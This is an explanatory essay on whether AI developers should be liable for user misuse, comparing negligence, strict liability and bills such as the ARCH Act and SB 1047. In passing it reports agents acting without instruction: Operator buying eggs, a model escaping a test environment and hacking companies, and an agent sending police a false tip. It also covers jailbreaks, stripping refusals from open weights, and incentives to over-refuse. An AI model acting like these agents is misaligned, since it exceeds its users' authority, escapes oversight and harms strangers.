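# Should AI Developers Be Liable for What Users Do With Their Models?

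## Who makes, adapts and uses a model, and what liability means

An AI developer is a company or person that trains an AI model. Once the developer releases the model, other people use it, some of them to commit fraud, break into computers or plan violence. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's model Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. A hacker who does this is liable for the theft under ordinary criminal and civil law. Courts have decided very little about whether the developer should also pay the victims, and legislators, scholars and AI companies disagree about it. The answer depends partly on legal rules and partly on who could have noticed the danger or stopped it, from the start of training to the user's last instruction.

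### From training to use

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers, called weights, which engineers do not set by hand. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how training produces them. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and secures the computing power to process it. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better next time. After many repetitions, the model predicts text well but does nothing else.

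Further training makes the model useful and adds many of its safeguards. In fine-tuning, people or other models supply examples of good answers, and the weights shift to make similar answers more likely. The same method can teach a model to refuse questions about making weapons. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to programming problems. After training, the developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. The developer may also connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act as an agent and carry out tasks with many steps.

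Ramakrishnan notes that a little extra fine-tuning or surrounding software can raise a model's performance on a task a good deal, so even the developer often cannot find out before release everything the model can do.

Downstream developers fine-tune or otherwise modify many models that others trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes two ways this can add risk. The change may make the model more capable, or it may weaken the safeguards. Either can happen by accident, as when a firm improves a model's coding for honest customers and dishonest ones benefit too. The downstream developer may have too little access to the underlying model to recognise the effects of its change, and the original developer cannot predict every change that others will make.

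A deployer offers or runs a model in a product or service, whether or not it trained the model. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the industry into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and point out that one company can occupy more than one stage, as OpenAI does by training its GPT models and deploying them as ChatGPT. Unlike a distant developer, a deployer knows the setting in which the model will be used and can shape it. A firm that sells a hiring tool knows that employers will use it on job applicants. The firm can write its own system prompt, and it decides which tools the model can use and who gets an account.

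The user gives the instructions and is often the only party who knows their purpose. Users of a model on someone else's server cannot change its weights, but they can try to jailbreak it, which means writing prompts that get around its safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised security test.

### Hosted access and downloaded weights

How much a developer can see and change after releasing a model depends on how it is released. The most common approach at the frontier is to keep the weights on servers the developer controls. Users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer can then require an account, and proof of age or profession for some capabilities. It can log and filter requests, have staff investigate suspicious patterns, close accounts, and retrain the model when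 a flaw turns up. Customers who fine-tune through the API do so on the developer's terms, so the developer can watch for attempts to remove safeguards and withdraw the altered copy.

Ramakrishnan calls these protections "decidedly imperfect" but substantial. He cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which reported in December 2025 that jailbreaking the best-protected models required longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request. Its testers still found weaknesses in every system they tried.

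A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of this control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, copy it, run it privately and alter it. Removing its trained refusals takes only modest skill, and researchers have shown that they could do it cheaply to one version of Meta's Llama 2. The developer cannot see the prompts, close a user's account, or recall or correct the copies if it later discovers a fault. Ramakrishnan judges that research into safeguards that survive tampering has not yet succeeded and may never succeed. Publishing the weights does let outside researchers examine them directly, which some safety research requires.

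However, a company that downloads the weights and sells access to the model from its own servers is the deployer, and it can control how people use the model because it has their accounts and logs. Nobody has that control when someone runs the same weights on a private machine.

Developers also use intermediate arrangements, called structured access, that give different people different levels of access. Under a scheme OpenAI announced in February 2026, users can verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work. Anthropic gave certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, access to one powerful model before releasing it more broadly. Unreleased weights can also be stolen, which gives the thief everything a download would have provided.

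### Misuse, malfunction and agents that exceed their instructions

Misuse is harm that a user causes with a model, on purpose or carelessly. The model may be working as it should. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack, breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it.

In a malfunction, the fault lies in the model's own behaviour, as when a medical chatbot gives a doctor plainly false information and a patient is harmed. An agent can also go beyond what its user asked. In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist found that OpenAI's agent Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31 on his credit card without being told to. The same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger spending, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). In a more serious incident in July 2026, an OpenAI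 model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company's database.

Misuse differs legally from the other two kinds of harm because it always involves another wrongdoer, who stands between the developer and the victim. When a model malfunctions or an agent strays, there may be no such person. The categories do overlap. If a user gets help with a break-in from a model its developer trained to refuse, the user has misused the model and a safeguard has also failed. The argument over liability for what users do is about misuse, and the other two kinds of harm enter it mainly because some bills and legal theories would put all three under one rule.

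### What a victim must prove

Such claims fall under tort law, which lets people harmed by wrongful or injurious conduct sue for a remedy. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, though legislatures can change or displace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives its purposes as compensation, deterrence and punishment. The most general claim is negligence, which makes a person liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To win, the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove duty, breach, damage and causation.

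The first requirement is that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, meaning a legal obligation to take care. A motorist owes one to pedestrians. Under California's general rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) sets out as existing law, everyone is responsible for injuries that result from their failure to take ordinary care. Judges make exceptions for public policy reasons. For example, they have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

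Breach means the defendant fell short of reasonable care. For a developer, the evidence might include whether it tested the model's hacking ability before release, or how it responded when its monitoring raised an alarm. Courts generally count a departure from industry safety standards heavily against a defendant, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

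The damage must be of a kind the law recognises, such as bodily injury or property damage. Courts are warier of pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to anyone's person or property. This matters a good deal for fraud and hacking. Ramakrishnan notes that if his novice had broken into a bank and taken a depositor's money, this rule might have complicated recovery.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the breach was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. This typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. A victim of AI-assisted crime may not get as far as arguing causation, because someone whose bank password is stolen, for example, may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one.

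A plaintiff who wins can recover compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. Courts add punitive damages only for especially bad conduct.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the plaintiff need not prove breach. American courts apply the rule to certain abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how great the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that training and releasing the most powerful models could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts rarely add activities to the list and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession.

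Product liability makes commercial sellers answer for defective products. The plaintiff must show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but in principle need not show that the seller was careless. In practice, carelessness can still matter. Since 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose restatements of the law judges often follow, has recommended judging a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which comes close to asking whether the designer was careless. A model also may not count as a product, since according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

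### Damages after harm, regulation before it

All of these claims begin with an injury, but regulation can apply before anyone is harmed. A legislature or agency can require developers to test their models, report incidents or obtain a licence before releasing a model, and can punish those that don't comply. Under California's SB 53, an example from Curl and Rozenshtein, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or follow its own safety framework. Such a fine goes to the state, whereas damages go to the victim and depend on the size of the loss.

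The two systems affect each other. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance usually helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

Tort law applies to AI without a new statute. Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence as the main rule, holds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers developers today. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), worries that broad liability would stifle innovation, but agrees that tort law applies unless a statute removes it. He says software makers have mostly escaped it so far because their products are intangible, nobody has defined what a careful programmer does, and customers sign contracts that disclaim liability. Those contracts offer developers little protection against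 claims from strangers, such as a person hacked by a user, who have usually signed nothing with the developer.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected it and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California rule bars only the autonomy defense. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim.

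The dispute is over how far liability reaches, and courts have decided few cases. When the American Law Institute began its project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, the project's reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said there was not yet enough case law to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Legislators have introduced some bills that would widen developers' liability and others that would narrow it.

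### The retail-chain case

An invented case makes the rival positions easier to compare. A developer runs a general-purpose model on its own servers and sells subscriptions to it. One subscriber uses it to break into the computer systems of a retail chain that has never dealt with the developer. The chain loses $50 million. The subscriber has only $20,000, so even if the chain recovered all of it, $49.98 million of the loss would remain.

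## The case for strict liability: developers pay even if they were careful

Under strict liability, the retail chain would have to prove that the developer's model helped cause the break-in and that the break-in cost it $50 million, but not that the developer was careless. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly and monitored user accounts closely. Some scholars would apply this rule to all AI harms. Those who write about general-purpose models mostly want it for the most dangerous ones, which they compare with dynamite, nuclear power and pet tigers.

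### Whoever profits should bear the cost

An English court made the moral argument for strict liability in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The court reasoned that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does. If the machine is profitable, the owner can afford to pay, and if it isn't, it "ought to be suppressed", because otherwise the loss falls on the community or the injured person.

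The law professor Gabriel Weil makes an economic argument for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He describes the danger from frontier models as a negative externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. A developer that releases a model capable of helping terrorists build a bioweapon collects the revenue, while strangers bear most of the risk. The textbook remedy is to make the developer pay for any resulting harm.

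Weil considers a tax but rejects it. A tax suits climate change because economists can estimate the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, while nobody can trace a particular climate harm to a particular emission. With AI, he expects the risk added by one company's decisions to be hard to measure in advance, but the resulting harm to be easier to trace to a particular model. His expectation about tracing harm is weakest for misuse, where victims may not know that the criminal used a model.

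He develops the proposal in a law review article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which first circulated as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within tight limits. Strict liability would close the first gap. To close the second, he would let courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one.

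Weil does not think this would stifle innovation. In his view, strict liability, properly applied, discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. If a developer can make its model much safer without making it much less useful, the threat of liability mostly pushes it to do that, even if that delays the release.

### How much of the activity to allow

Economists also favour strict liability because it affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store instead of a much shorter one. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the choice of route negligent. If the driver had to pay for every injury he caused, he would take the scenic route only when the view was worth more to him than the added danger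 to others.

The developer in the retail-chain case similarly decides whether strangers may use its model for security work, and how many of them. A court applying negligence would probably look harder at how well the developer monitored the accounts it had already opened than at those decisions.

Weil takes the argument further in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. Some harm will come from model behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. He argues that in such cases a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, and that negligence law does not cover the decision to build or release the model.

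Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which a developer sued over a model's dangerous behaviour had argued that the behaviour could not be prevented. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

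This answer is good where the model itself goes wrong but weaker where users misuse it. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many claims about widely useful capabilities early, so that fear of juries does not keep those capabilities off the market. A developer that can count on early dismissal has little legal reason to reconsider how widely it sells its model.

Weil also expects strict liability to encourage safety research. Under negligence, he argues, a developer need only adopt well-established precautions, so it gains little legal protection from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every injury, so it saves money whenever it finds a new way to prevent one. Weil notes that van der Merwe and colleagues, whose view of tort law he otherwise criticises, accept that only strict liability has this effect.

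### Proving what happened inside the laboratory

The practical argument for strict liability is that victims would struggle to prove a developer was careless, because the company holds the records of how it designed, trained and tested the model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this point in its two-page case for legislation, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026): "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts, because judges and juries would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

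Lawsuits can ease this difficulty by forcing some of the information out. In the suits over suicides that followed conversations with ChatGPT, the families' complaints already allege in detail that OpenAI cut short its safety testing. Ramakrishnan takes these allegations as evidence that plaintiffs have the means and the motive to investigate. They want to prove serious wrongdoing anyway, because it can raise the damages.

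Under a negligence rule, a victim must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the retail chain proves that the developer skipped a round of safety tests, it must still show that the tests would have made a difference, for instance because the developer would have found the model's hacking ability and added a safeguard that would have stopped this subscriber. Weil argues that this may be difficult to prove because AI models are opaque. Under strict liability, the chain would not have to prove it, since its claim would not rely on any particular failure.

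Ramakrishnan thinks courts would cope. They have relaxed the rules of proof before, when the ordinary rules would have shut out a class of deserving plaintiffs. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Even under strict liability, the chain would still have to show that the hacker used this developer's model and that the model made a difference.

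The choice of rule also affects whether a company looks for risks. A participant in *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum discussion, observed that a negligence rule can reward a company for not looking, because a test that reveals a danger becomes evidence against the company if it releases the model anyway. Strict liability removes part of that incentive, since the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan thinks this solves only part of the problem at best. Evidence that the company knew could still bring punitive damages, and a company that pays for all the harm its model causes has even more reason to avoid creating evidence that the model caused it.

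### The rule for abnormally dangerous activities

The strict liability rule that American courts apply to abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities might fit AI developers. The courts developed it from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case decided in 1868. The American Law Institute's 1977 restatement lists six factors for them to weigh: the risk of harm, how severe the harm is likely to be, how far care can reduce the danger, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place where the defendant carries it on, and how much good it does.

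Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies these factors to software that health-care providers use to choose patients for extra care, which favoured white patients over Black ones. She concludes that using it is arguably abnormally dangerous. Nobody misused the software, however, so her example does not test whether the doctrine applies when a criminal uses a developer's product to harm someone.

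Henson thinks the six factors fit AI awkwardly and would change them. She would drop common use and suitable place. She would also have courts ask whether anyone can foresee the harms, even with reasonable care, because developers admit that they do not fully understand what their systems do. Her rule would impose strict liability only for injury to people, land and personal property, and only where the use of the tool could count as abnormally dangerous.

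Henson models the rest of her scheme on the law on nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator of a nuclear plant must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the industry pays a share of the excess, up to a limit. For the most serious accidents, operators give up their usual defences, so victims only have to prove their losses and what caused them. Henson would combine strict liability for AI with two similar layers of compulsory insurance and a cap on what companies owe.

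Weil agrees with her about strict liability but opposes the cap. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should carry the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or pay an insurer to carry it. He thinks Price-Anderson is a sensible model only if the main aim is to compensate victims, whereas his main aim is to make developers more careful.

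Porcaro (2026), who teaches at Duke Law School, made a similar proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* after the OpenAI model escaped that July. By his count, the escape had led to at least four breaches. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the first one reported, at the AI company Hugging Face. Porcaro compares advanced models to dynamite blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. He suggests a rule that might make the company hosting a model and the user who misuses it jointly and severally liable, so that the victim could collect the whole loss from either. In the retail-chain case, the developer hosts the model, so it would have to cover the $49.98 million that the subscriber could not pay.

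Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine only to activities that threaten physical injury and property damage, whereas hackers mostly cause financial loss and steal data. Ramakrishnan adds two more obstacles, one of which is that courts usually refuse to apply the doctrine to sellers. A blasting crew is strictly liable, but a company that sells a dangerous product usually isn't when the danger comes from a buyer's misuse. In almost every misuse case, the developer is in the same position as that seller.

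The other obstacle is that, under the institute's later restatement, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous. As more companies learn to build models with dangerous abilities, it will become harder to argue that building them is uncommon. Weil accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would extend the doctrine significantly, though he thinks the extension fits the doctrine's purpose. A legislature could make this change with one sentence in a statute, whereas a court would have to take several new steps at once.

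### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a model bill, a draft for state legislatures to adopt. Under its fifth section, a frontier AI developer that develops, trains and releases a frontier model is carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer is therefore strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

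A company counts as a frontier developer if it develops or controls a frontier model and has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The figure is in brackets in the Act's text so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe as the Act defines it. Single-purpose tools don't qualify.

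Four kinds of harm count as catastrophic:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose failure would cripple the state's security, economy, public health or safety
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The deaths and injuries need not come from one event. They can add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models.

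The Act covers only "harm caused by an AI model" and does not define when a model has caused harm that a user inflicted on purpose. The institute evidently means to include misuse, since its example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. As under California's statute, a developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously. It could still argue that its part in the harm was too remote for any reasonable jury to call it a proximate cause. Deployers and users are exempt from this liability, though other laws still apply to them. A developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

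The retail chain would get nothing from the ARCH Act. Its $50 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold for property damage, and much of the cost of a break-in may not be property damage at all. Few retailers would count as critical infrastructure. If subscribers used the same developer's models for more than twenty break-ins of this size within a year, the victims might argue that their combined losses exceeded the threshold. Otherwise the chain would have to sue for negligence or under product liability, both of which the Act leaves in place. Those rules would also still cover most AI-assisted fraud and hacking.

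### From proposal to politics

Interest in strict liability grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, connected this interest to several incidents in which AI agents acted on their own. One of Anthropic's internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The White House then ordered the leading companies to disclose any similar incidents. Kahn also cautioned that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

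At a hearing at the end of September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley's stance put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

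In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a term from negligence law, so such a bill could widen liability without making it strict. Some writers in the press continued to advocate strict liability. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026), republished in November from The Conversation, presents it as a way to shift risk from society to the companies.

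The incidents that Kahn describes were not misuse, and comparisons with animals suit them well. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that the owner of a pet tiger must pay when it bites off a neighbour's hand, however careful the owner was. An agent that strays from its task resembles the tiger. But the comparison is not enough to justify holding the developer liable when a subscriber decides to rob a retail chain, because the plan is the subscriber's own.

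### Benefits the developer cannot collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection starts from cases where strict liability for misuse seems plainly wrong. In one, a model teaches programming to someone who then empties a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model makes it much easier to send large numbers of e-mails, which lets a criminal spread malicious software to more computers. Both models did something useful and did it well. Under a general rule of strict liability, both developers would pay, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

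Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability on economic grounds. The developer would bear all the costs of its model but collect only part of the benefits. When a model helps a programmer fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs that software is safer, and almost none of them pay the developer. A company in this position will be too cautious. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

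Suppose, for example, that answering a certain kind of security question is worth 5 cents to the person who asks it and $5 to strangers whose software becomes safer. One answer in ten million leads to a break-in costing $1 million, so the average harm per answer is 10 cents. Answering does far more good than harm, but the developer can charge the user at most 5 cents. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of at least 5 cents per answer, so it would do better to refuse.

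*Powell v. Fall* seems to offer the reply that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan answers that liability affects not only whether a developer stays in business, but also which customers it serves and which questions its model will answer. Some products that do enormous good have also struggled to cover their costs under strict rules. He believes liability, including strict product liability, has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

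Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, and Weil have a better reply. They argue that if an activity benefits outsiders, the government should reward it directly and still make the people who carry it out pay for the harm it causes. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that do the most good, and notes that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies. He sees excusing developers from paying for harm as a subsidy too, but a poorly targeted one, because it does not distinguish useful projects from others.

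Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the incentive to refuse. If the developer in the example received $1 billion from the government, the developer would still lose 5 cents each time its model answered the question. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would change its decision. Officials would have to work out such payments for the many uses of a general-purpose model, and he thinks they are unlikely to do this soon or well.

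Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument on this point, but his objection applies to only part of what models do. If the user in the example valued the answer at 50 cents, the developer could charge enough to cover the 10 cents of expected harm, and its competitors would face the same cost. Strict liability would then raise the price without making the developer refuse the request, so the objection is weakest for commercial services whose users would pay for the risk they create. It is strongest where the benefits go to people who aren't customers, as with security research, or where a developer can't charge more for riskier requests.

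### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Strict liability would cause fewer refusals if it covered only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, and left out tutoring and e-mail. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw that line clearly. If a model can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, a court might well call that ability abnormally dangerous. It would then have to decide about a model that can only find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and about another that finds them in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, and Ramakrishnan argues that weighing that harm against the reasons for release is what courts already do in negligence cases.

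He adds that once many models can find software flaws, releasing one more may help defenders more than attackers, and a rule that ignores this benefit becomes harder to justify.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to a rule that singles out AI as a category. An AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot, and he finds no theory of tort law that would justify separate systems for AI harms and other harms. Under such a rule, a retailer whose attacker used a model could recover damages without proving fault, while a retailer robbed by a hacker using ordinary software would have to prove that someone was careless. Henderson would leave most AI harms to negligence and product liability, and have legislatures write specific statutes for activities that could cause a catastrophe.

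The ARCH Act is close to what he describes. It draws the line by counting deaths, injuries and dollars after the event, so a court doesn't have to grade each ability separately. But developers still have to decide before release what their models should refuse, and the limit of 100 deaths is easier to reach than it looks, because separate deaths add up over a year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach it through individual suicides, poisonings and killings, if courts found that the model had caused them. Its developer would then have the same reason to make it refuse questions about medicine doses as Ramakrishnan describes under a general rule of strict liability.

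## The case for liability for carelessness or a defective model

American courts already have a rule between strict liability and no liability, which makes a developer liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Several bills would also make it liable if its model was defective. Under either rule, a developer that did enough to prevent misuse would generally owe the retail chain nothing, even though the chain has lost $50 million. The dispute is then over how much prevention is enough.

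### Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the loss it prevents

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge in New York Harbor broke loose and sank while its attendant was away, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L).

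Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a precaution's cost should be compared with how much it lowers the expected loss. Suppose the developer in the retail-chain case could have screened its users' requests for signs of a break-in, and that this would have cut the chance of the $50 million loss from 4% to 1%. The expected loss would have fallen from $2 million to $500,000, so the screening was worth $1.5 million. If it cost $1 million, the developer was careless to omit it and owes the chain $50 million, but if it cost $2 million, the developer was not careless and the chain bears the loss.

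Under strict liability, the developer would make the same choice about this safeguard. It would spend $1 million to avoid $1.5 million in expected damages, but would not spend $2 million. The rules differ in who pays for the break-ins that happen anyway.

A full comparison includes the protection that screening gives every business a subscriber might attack, and the honest work it blocks. If the $1 million system made the model refuse security questions whose answers were worth $800,000 to users and strangers, its total cost would be $1.8 million, and omitting it would be reasonable. Negligence can account for the lost benefits to strangers, which is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring it to strict liability.

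The chain must also prove that the omission caused its loss, and it may be unable to do so even if the omission was careless. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 4% to 1% would stop three break-ins in four, so it would probably have stopped this one. A safeguard that cuts the risk only to 3% would still be worth $500,000, so leaving it out would be careless if it cost $300,000. But it would stop only one break-in in four, so the chain would probably lose. Negligence therefore gives developers little reason to adopt cheap safeguards that each help a little, unless courts relax the rules of proof.

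### Judging with hindsight

Nobody has a long record of AI-assisted break-ins from which to calculate a figure like 4%. Jurors have to estimate the risk after learning that the loss happened, which distorts their judgement. In a 1995 experiment by the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, one group considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. A second group learned that the flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the same precaution.

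Jurors in the retail-chain case might put the original risk at 10%. They would then value the safeguard at $4.5 million and find the developer careless for refusing to spend $2 million on it, even though the refusal was reasonable. Other developers would learn to buy safeguards that cost more than they are worth, or to make their models refuse more requests. A negligence rule would produce some of the excessive caution that Ramakrishnan expects from strict liability.

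This bias is a real weakness, but it gives developers no reason to prefer strict liability, under which they would pay in every such case. A developer can protect itself by recording, before release, how likely it thought an attack was, which safeguards it considered and why it rejected some of them. Judges can keep the weakest claims from a jury. Courts still apply negligence to doctors and carmakers, who face the same bias.

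### Reasonable care in a young industry

Another objection is that no standard of care exists yet, so a company cannot know in advance which tests and filters it must use to comply.

Courts can find a company negligent even if its industry has not agreed on standard practices. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Learned Hand's cases, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That answers the objection as a matter of law, but developers still face uncertainty, because a company could do everything its competitors do and still be found liable.

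Some scholars whom Ramakrishnan cites, including Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, would hold AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. Ramakrishnan himself suggests a rule for developers that wrongfully cause a catastrophe. A legislature could impose extra damages on the company and make its directors personally liable if the company left out a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the catastrophe.

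California nearly enacted a statutory duty of care for AI developers. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill mainly covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm, and the word "enabling" extended that duty to misuse. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators softened it after developers objected.

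The bill set a high threshold for critical harm. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other comparably grave harms counted too. The retail chain's loss would not have qualified. Victims of larger disasters would not have gained a new right to sue either, because the bill left enforcement of the duty to the state attorney general.

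SB 1047 listed four factors for judging whether a developer had been careful, none of them conclusive: the quality of its written safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and other critics worried about its effect on open-weight developers. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but imposes no general duty of care. Even so, a plaintiff's lawyer can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework.

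### Why Ramakrishnan would build on negligence

Negligence applies to almost any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. Ramakrishnan lists several routes to harm that more specialised rules could miss: a company runs a model only internally, a thief steals the weights, a developer gives the weights away, or a developer carelessly entrusts a dangerous but properly working model to the wrong customer. The last is closest to the retail-chain case.

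Negligence also focuses on the developer's conduct. Some scholars would instead use vicarious liability, under which a developer would be liable for its model's wrongs much as an employer is liable for an employee's. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who gets instructions for a chemical weapon by convincing a model that he is preparing a defence against it. The model may have checked the story as carefully as a reasonable person would, but its developer may still have been careless if monitoring software would have detected what the user was doing.

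He adds that vicarious liability could encourage developers to choose a less effective safeguard. A developer might prevent more misuse by verifying users' identities than by training the model to refuse suspicious requests. But if liability depended on whether the model had behaved reasonably, the developer would have some incentive to train the model to refuse instead.

### A wider duty of care

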